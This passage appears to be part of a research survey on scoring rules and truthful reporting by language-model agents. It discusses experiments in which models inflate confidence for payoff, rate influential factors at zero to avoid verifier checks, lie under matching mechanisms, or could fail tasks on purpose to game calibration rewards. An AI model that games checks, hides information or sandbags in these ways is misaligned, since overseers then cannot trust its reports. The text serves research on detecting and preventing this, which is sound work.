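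The good results for the compensated rules have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested these rules only with the calculator, so we don't know whether agents that only read a description of the compensation would stop inflating their confidence. Under both rules, the highest-paying report was the initial figure in the prompt, so a model that ignored the payoffs and copied that figure would have looked like a perfect maximiser.

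The uncompensated rule is a better test of whether the models copy their initial figures or maximise their payoff. Two in six agents were already confident enough to be selected, and the other four could get the highest payoff only by changing their initial figures. Copying would therefore have been the best choice about a third of the time. The models made the best choice 78.3% of the time, so at least 45% of all reports were lies that earned the highest possible payoff.

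A calculator can also mislead an agent if the payoffs entered are wrong. In simulations where a program chose the reports, both compensated rules always led to the honest selection when the coordinator subtracted the exact benefit of being selected. When the coordinator misjudged that benefit by 5%, the selection matched the honest one in about 15% of cases under the plain compensated score and in 46.5% with the charge for displacement.

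### Reports that attract checks

A proper score can also fail because the report determines whether anyone checks it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. In one example, a model decides which of two candidates an employer is likely to hire. To check whether the job's punctuality requirement mattered, a verifier removes the requirement and asks again. The true influence of a part is the probability that changing it changes the answer, and the model earns a quadratic score for each rating that the verifier checks.

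Every check takes several new queries, so the verifier can't check everything. If it concentrates on the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid checks by rating everything as unimportant.

Suppose a question has two parts, and changing either one changes the answer half the time. The verifier can check one part by changing it three times. An honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average, because the answer can't change in exactly half of three trials. The quadratic score still rewards honesty about any part the verifier checks. But if the verifier chooses what to check in proportion to the ratings, a model that rates both parts at zero avoids the check and loses nothing, so it does better than an honest model.

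If the verifier picks the part at random, the honest model still loses 0.083, but the model that reports zeros loses 0.333. Only some checks need to be random. If the verifier makes a share α of them random, the model that reports zeros loses 0.333α, so honesty pays better once α exceeds a quarter. With ten trials per check instead of three, a share of about 9% is enough, because the honest model loses less to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that making 10% of checks random made honesty pay better than reporting zeros in almost all of their data.

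If only a small share of the checks is random, a model can still gain by misreporting its ratings slightly. Suppose one part changes the answer half the time and the other always does. An honest rating of 1 for the second part never loses anything, so the model gains by drawing checks towards that part. If 30% of the checks are random, its best rating for the first part is about 0.46 instead of the honest 0.5. The gain is less than 0.001, but honesty isn't exactly a best response. Zhang and colleagues prove only that honesty does better than reporting all zeros, and they tested smaller distortions numerically.

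They also ran a program that always maximised its expected score. When checks followed the ratings, it rated 36.9% of the parts at zero although they had influenced the answer, and it reported the other 63.1% truthfully. Those truthful ratings were probably zeros too, because when the researchers added a bonus for each reported part that the verifier checked, the program exaggerated the influence of 63.1% of the parts, all of which had none. So an agent that rates everything at zero can appear honest about nearly two thirds of the parts. With random checks, the program was truthful about every part, and with a random share of 10% it was truthful about 98% of them.

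### Payoff tables and described rules

Zhang and colleagues then gave the choice to five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each question came with a menu of ratings that included the accurate ratings, all zeros, all high ratings, equal ratings for every part, and some mixtures. One version of the prompt listed the expected reward next to each option and told the model to pick the highest. The other version only described how the verifier would choose what to check, and told the model to work out which option would earn the most reward.

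When the rewards were listed, the models almost always chose all zeros if checks followed the ratings and the accurate ratings if checks were random. When they had only the description, they chose the accurate ratings much less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models respond strongly to stated incentives but are much less likely to work out incentives themselves.

This is a weak test of best response, because the model only had to choose the largest number on a list. The researchers had combined the score, the verifier's policy and the true influence of each part into one figure per option, and the prompt told the model what to do with it. A model could succeed without understanding anything about the verifier. The ticket buyers in Pittsburgh had a harder task, because they had to combine two chances of winning on their own, and fewer than half of them chose the best pair.

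A more demanding experiment could list what each rating would earn after each possible check and leave the averaging to the model. The researchers could also pair the rewards for random checks with a description of checks that depend on the ratings. A model that interpreted the description correctly would detect the contradiction, while one that only picked the largest number would choose the accurate ratings.

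The runs with only a description are hard to interpret. The description of checks that follow the ratings included a strong hint, because it stated that the verifier would essentially never check a part the models rated zero. But the models also had to identify which ratings on the menu were accurate, and they are often wrong about what influences them.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings without offering payment, the models' average score was 0.965 on school mathematics problems, where 1 is perfect, 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes, and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions with a list of supporting facts. A model that rated every part at 0.5 would have scored at least 0.75 on each of these three sets. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed its answer to a single paragraph, although removing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer.

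Zhang and colleagues call ratings truthful if they match the measured influence, whether or not the model believes them. A model that sincerely misjudges its own reasons would therefore count as untruthful. If a model does not choose the accurate ratings under random checks, it may have misunderstood the payment, or it may have understood it and chosen the ratings it believed.

The models also responded to experience. In repeated games, the prompt included their running total and the results of earlier checks. The models hid more of the parts that mattered when checks followed the ratings than when checks were random. This gap was clearest in 20-round games with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it appeared early and stayed about the same size. Zhang and colleagues take these games as evidence of which way incentives push the models, but not as evidence that the models reach a best response.

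### Mechanisms the models may already know

Models responded better to a bare description in an experiment on matching markets. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), five applicants ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a fixed procedure then assigned one place to each applicant. A model played each applicant and knew everyone's true preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts explained each procedure without naming it or revealing whether honesty was the best strategy.

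Under deferred acceptance, a place provisionally accepts an applicant but can still drop him for another applicant it prefers. An applicant therefore loses nothing by asking for his favourite place first, and an honest ranking is always a best response. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final. If an applicant asks for a popular place first and fails to get it, his second choice may already be full, so he can sometimes gain by lying about his ranking.

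The models behaved much as the theory predicts. In two of the markets that researchers had also tested with people, the models submitted honest rankings 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. When applicants chose in random order, which also makes honesty a best response, 99–100% of the models' rankings were honest, compared with 40–60% for people in earlier experiments. Under the Boston mechanism, the models often lied, and lying tended to get them places they liked at least as much as the ones they would have got if everyone had been honest.

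Other results fit the theory less well. Honesty is also always a best response under top trading cycles, where applicants in effect trade their priority at one place for a position at another. But Gemini's honesty rate under this procedure was usually only 70–90%. It was higher under a modified form of deferred acceptance in which lying can get an applicant a better place. The models lied less than people did under that modified procedure, and when they lied, they often ended up with a worse place. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the applicants were job seekers than when they were students or parents, even though the markets were otherwise identical.

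Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes named a procedure or mentioned its dominant strategy, although the prompt contained neither. The models may have recognised a textbook case and recalled the recommended strategy. Recall works as well as calculation when the textbook applies, but it could fail if a change to the procedure makes lying profitable. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing unfamiliar procedures, or familiar ones with a small change that reverses the textbook advice.

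The quadratic score is a textbook case too. A model that reads about it may apply the result that honesty maximises the expected score without accounting for the separate benefit of selection. This could be another reason why almost half of the eligible agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment stayed below the cutoff.

### What payment means to a model

Economists who pay people for forecasts assume that those people want the money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that assuming any particular utility function for a language model is hard to justify, and that offering a model a credible incentive in a simulation is difficult.

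A model that responds to a described payment may only be following instructions. Zhang and colleagues told the models in their prompts that their objective was to maximise their expected reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can find the best-paying report when told to. The theory requires that ability, but it also requires the payment itself to motivate the agent. A model that maximises its reward because it was instructed to might equally ignore the reward if instructed to do that.

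Offering larger payments under a strictly proper scoring rule wouldn't show how much a model cares about payment. Doubling every payment leaves the best report unchanged, so a model that cares a great deal and one that cares slightly should report the same number. Researchers could instead tell a model to report honestly and then offer it increasing amounts for a particular lie. If it lied only when the offer was large enough, that would be some evidence that it was weighing the payment against the instruction.

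A manager may therefore gain little by adding a description of a proper score to a plain request for an honest probability. The description could even do harm if it also reveals a benefit from lying. But leaving payments out of the prompt won't always prevent strategic reporting, because a model instructed to get its proposal accepted still has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

These experiments also didn't require the models to decide whether more information was worth its cost. Zhou and colleagues fixed the documents before the agents made their final reports, Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings after the model had answered, and Hoshino and colleagues supplied the preferences. In an experiment that did test this decision, the cost might also exist only in the prompt, and the researchers would have to ask what it meant to the model, as they would for the payment.

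Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model's reports with its decisions, without assuming that it acts to earn any particular payment. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition. In separate conversations, they gave the models the same cases and asked them to choose an action. If the reported probability contains all the model's information relevant to its decision, then the action should not help predict whether the patient has the condition once the probability is known.

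Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of a hundred patients but treats only some of them. If the treated patients are ill more often than the others, the model's decisions used information missing from its reports. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps between reports and decisions in tasks from four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models tested. They also checked whether the models' choices shifted consistently towards actions that suit a sick patient as the reported probability rose.

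An agent can pass both tests and still misreport. If it always reports 0.7 when it believes 0.8, and shades its other beliefs in the same regular way, its reports lose no information and rise and fall with its beliefs. Its decisions will look like those of an honest agent with somewhat different preferences. The tests can therefore detect when a model leaves information out of its reports, but not when it shades them in a regular way that a manager could correct if she knew about it.

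## Language models trained on scoring rules

A developer can also use a scoring rule without offering the model anything. She scores its reports during training and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. The theory assumes that the agent searches for high-scoring reports, but here the training algorithm does the searching. After many rounds, the model may report much as a best responder would, even if it has never read the rule, doesn't represent it internally and doesn't want a high score.

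A payment works through the agent's own expectations, so no proper rule could correct the analyst who honestly reported 0.95 when his signal was right 80% of the time. Training instead adjusts reports according to outcomes. If a model's reports of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, training lowers them towards 0.8, whether the model was overconfident or exaggerating. The resulting report may be accurate but not match what the model believes.

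### How training moves a stated probability

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly with frequency p, and states a probability r that it is right. Under the quadratic rule its average score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The slope of this expression in r is 2(p − r). Gradient ascent changes r by a small multiple of the slope, so r moves toward p. If p is 0.8 and the multiple is 0.1, r moves from 0.95 to 0.92 and then to 0.896. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

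Random variation in outcomes slows the final approach further, because the developer has to estimate the slope from those outcomes. On average, a report of 0.8 scores only 0.01 more than a report of 0.7, so she needs about 250 answers before the gain exceeds two standard errors. She needs about 1,000 to tell 0.8 from 0.75.

A language model writes its probability as text, so she can't adjust r directly. In reinforcement learning, she samples several responses to a question, scores them, and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. If the model always writes 0.95, it never produces a 0.8 for her to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that the confidences a model states before training limit what it can learn this way. In its experiments, first fine-tuning the model on examples spanning the whole range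 of confidence improved the results of five training methods.

A reward can train a model to be truthful even though truth is not the best response to it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model gives each possible answer a probability and a program then picks one answer at random, using those probabilities. The reward is 1 if the picked answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. Let r<sub>a</sub> be the probability of answer a, let c<sub>a</sub> be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and let ∇ be the slope with respect to the parameters. The average adjustment is

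Σ r<sub>a</sub>(c<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>) ∇log r<sub>a</sub> = Σ (c<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>) ∇r<sub>a</sub> = −½ ∇ Σ (c<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)²,

which is half the slope of the quadratic score. Training therefore stops when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. But suppose an analyst received this reward as a payment for a forecast of a rise or a fall. If he believed 0.8, he would report 0.65, because less lopsided probabilities reduce the average deduction. He would expect 0.045 instead of the zero he gets for honesty. The algorithm never finds this distortion, because it treats the deduction as a fixed number and ignores how changing r changes it.

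### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and the stated confidence doesn't matter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a quadratic score to this reward. If ω is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their model receives

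ω − (r − ω)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, this reward averages p² − (r − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. On a question with two equally likely answers, the reward is the sum of the V-shaped rule and the quadratic rule, apart from a constant. It is also a rescaled version of the payment that led the analyst to recommend the better of two projects.

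Under the quadratic score alone, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, like the test-taker in Pęski and Stewart's example. The reward for being right removes this temptation under the quadratic score but not under the logarithmic one. With a logarithmic score the average reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is negative when p is between zero and about 0.65. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore earn more from a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness solves the problem for any bounded score, but no finite reward solves it for the logarithmic one.

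They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They also trained a model for correctness alone and a separate classifier to predict when its answers were right. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group.

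| | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Average squared error | Right answers, six unfamiliar sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained for correctness and the quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

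Adding the score greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a squared error of 0.235 and no calibration error. The model therefore only had to learn its average success rate to achieve most of the fall in squared error from 0.37 to 0.21. It did learn somewhat more than that, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

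Calibration error also fell on unfamiliar questions, but at 0.21 it is still large. When the model was trained on mathematics problems, the score reduced calibration error on similar problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues' prompt told the model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, but this improved calibration less than the reward did. When they gave the same instruction to the model trained for correctness alone, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using confidence that the model states while reasoning.

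*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score and avoided the incentive for deliberate mistakes in a different way. The model wrote its answer first, and training then adjusted only its confidence in that answer. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Meta's Llama-3-8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, so the model learned much more than its average success rate.

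They then tested the model on other subjects without further training. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it rose from 0.282 to 0.293, although the model became better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The model may have learned to report its beliefs, but had poorly calibrated beliefs about common sense. Or it may have learned which signs indicate an error in trivia, some of which also apply to medicine. Both explanations predict the same figures, so these tests can't distinguish between them.

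### Scoring models against each other

When the developer doesn't know the right answers, she can reward a model for how its answers relate to other answers, much as the earlier schemes paid people according to their peers' reports. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec devised for surveys in 2004, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). They sampled 64 responses to the same true-or-false question from one model. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true".

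An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. If the predicted share of "true" is 50% in every response, and 60% of the responses are "true", then "true" earns log 1.2 = 0.18 and "false" earns log 0.8 = −0.22. Each response also earns a score for the accuracy of its prediction. An honest respondent should expect his own view to be more common than others predict, because he takes his opinion as evidence about theirs.

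Mytsyk and colleagues wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt the user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions that included a user's view. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated a view fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the view stated rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model on the right answers reduced the share of changed answers to 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with the right answers reduced it to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation.

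Their theory assumes that each response comes from a strategic agent that updates by Bayes' rule and tries to maximise its own score. Under this assumption, they prove that in a large group a sycophantic response scores lower on average than an honest one. They note that this doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

Several of their results are hard to explain by best response:

- Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward, although that score doesn't depend on the answer given.
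- A variant of the truth serum that makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups did not reduce sycophancy. Another scheme with weaker guarantees did.
- On the same questions, the full reward produced no significant reduction in three of the four other models they tried.

They suggest that a reward has to be higher for rarer answers, so that honest responses score higher than the sycophantic ones in the same group. A noisier reward could also explain why the variant failed. They ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

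The truth serum would reward the group just as well if every response stated the opposite of its belief, so a best responder could settle on either convention. Training is likely to find the honest one, because the model starts out mostly honest and would have to pass through lower-scoring mixtures to reach the other. The starting point thus determines which equilibrium is played, whereas the theory relied on a convention among agents.

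Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored longer answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the second participant scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. They prove that if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. With different starting beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of participants and experts are large and representative enough.

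To test the reward, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Using a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

However, only one of the four participants that supplied the answers was instructed to deceive. In a separate test with a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was less susceptible to this. The correlation between score and correctness was also weak, at 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with seven billion. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend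 to be low for any right-or-wrong measure, but a negative one means that wrong answers tended to score higher. When they compared average scores with accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Neither method can correct a mistake that all the respondents share. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward pushes a model towards its existing beliefs, so the reward would preserve any error in them.

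### Deciding when to search

Some models now choose whether to search for evidence, much as the analyst chooses whether to do the research. In the running example, research raises the chance of naming the right side from 0.5 to 0.8. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, this is worth 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, of which 0.30 comes from the reward for correctness and 0.09 from the quadratic score. On hard questions, the quadratic score instead makes searching worth less. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.4, it is worth 0.30 under the reward for correctness alone but only 0.15 under the combined reward.

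The developer also has to penalize searching, or the model will learn to search whenever it helps at all. She has an advantage over the manager because she can set the penalty herself, while the manager had to infer the analyst's costs. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies a calibration reward to models that search before answering, and compares that reward with a penalty for excessive searching.

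*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) instead scores each search by how much the evidence raises an estimate of the conclusion's reliability. If the model doesn't search, its score is the current reliability minus a fixed reference level. This discourages pointless searches, but it can also penalise useful ones. Suppose an analyst would have reported 0.9 without searching, and the evidence shows that the probability is only 0.6. His quadratic score rises by 0.09 on average, and the manager avoids a bad purchase. A score based on the gain in reliability would still penalise the search.

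How much a model searches can strongly affect its calibration. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 on forecasts of news events, without training it on the score. When the model received no news after the first day, it kept revising its forecasts and became overconfident. Its skill score, which compares its squared error with that of a reference forecast, eventually became negative. The model also performed far below the reference when it could search only once per question, and much better when it could search fresh news repeatedly.

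### Measuring what a model believes

Good calibration doesn't show that language models or human forecasters report what they believe. To test whether they do, researchers need a measure of belief that doesn't come from the report.

Asking a model the same question many times is one way to check its stated confidence. If it answers "Canberra" in 70 of 100 samples and "Sydney" in the other 30, a stated confidence of 0.95 in "Canberra" is hard to reconcile with its behaviour. Before Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training, agreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones in 82% of pairs, compared with 59% for stated confidence. But the amount of agreement depends on how much randomness the developer allows, and a model can repeat the same lie in every sample.

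Damani and colleagues used repeated answers to check whether a model's stated confidences were consistent. Confidences of 0.8 in one answer and 0.7 in a rival answer, for example, are inconsistent because they sum to more than 1. After training on the score, the total confidence across conflicting answers was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions. A model can still shade its reports while keeping the total at 1, by understating its confidence in its favourite answer and overstating its confidence in the others by the same total amount.

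A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's internal activity. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), probes on small models estimated confidence with an average calibration error of 0.043, and these estimates helped decide when a search was unnecessary. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe on the untrained Llama model ranked the right answer as more probable than the wrong one in 82% of pairs. The model therefore contained information about its errors that its stated confidence left out.

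This is not enough to call the stated confidence a lie. Researchers train such a probe on right and wrong answers, so it uses anything that predicts correctness, even if the model doesn't. The trivia probe also did badly on common-sense questions, with a calibration error of 0.48, so it had not found a general measure of belief. A weak probe doesn't show that the information is missing, either. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a simple probe reached only 55% on HotpotQA, while the model they trained on the score reached 69% by stating its confidence in words. Researchers could get stronger evidence by altering the activity the probe reads and checking whether the model's choices change.

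Researchers can also compare a model's reports with its choices, as Yamin and colleagues did with medical decisions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model can run a search that guarantees a right answer but reduces its reward by 0.1. It should search only if it thinks its own answer has less than a 90% chance of being right, so a model that reports a 95% chance and then searches is acting on a different probability from the one it reported. This assumes that the model is trying to maximize the reward in the example, but it may instead search out of a habit from earlier training.

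Agreement between a model's report, its choice and a probe is better evidence of a belief if nobody trained them to agree. If a developer uses the same outcomes to train a model's reported confidence and its decisions to search, the two may match because they fit the same data. She would learn little from the match about whether either expresses a belief.

### Reports that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the report doesn't affect what happens. Suppose instead that investors follow a model's forecasts, so that a stock's chance of rising is 0.5 + k(r − 0.5) when the model reports r. The average quadratic score is then

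0.75 + (2k − 1)(r − 0.5)².

If k is 0.4, the model scores highest by reporting 0.5, which matches the resulting chance that the stock rises. If k is 0.8, it scores highest by reporting 0 or 1. A report of 1 makes the stock rise 90% of the time and scores 0.90 on average, although the forecast is wrong by 0.1. An accurate report of 0.5 scores only 0.75.

The reports a model learns to make depend on how the developer trains it. She can collect outcomes, treat them as unaffected by the model's reports, and move the reports towards the observed frequencies. With k at 0.8, a report of 0.9 leads to a rise 82% of the time, so she lowers the report, and repeated rounds bring it to 0.5. She can instead let the model try different reports, wait for the outcomes they cause, and reinforce the reports that score best, which teaches it to make extreme forecasts. The model that best responds to the score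 is therefore less accurate than one trained as if its reports had no influence on outcomes.

Agents that state their confidence while they work can affect the outcome more directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on several calibration rewards. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate at the steps where it reported was 0.057. Always reporting 0.475 would give an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for always reporting 0.057. The paper therefore attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how often it fails. For confidence reported early in a task, the chance that a success received a higher value than a failure rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

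An agent could also raise its calibration score by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. If success is already rare, a developer might not notice. Bani-Harouni and colleagues fixed the answer before training the confidence, but she can't do that here because the agent still has to act. She can add a reward for success large enough to outweigh the gain from deliberate failure, or ask a second model for the forecast. The second model can't sabotage the task, but it may have less information about the agent's plans. If she stops the agent whenever the forecast is low, a false prediction of failure goes untested, like the analyst's lie about project A.
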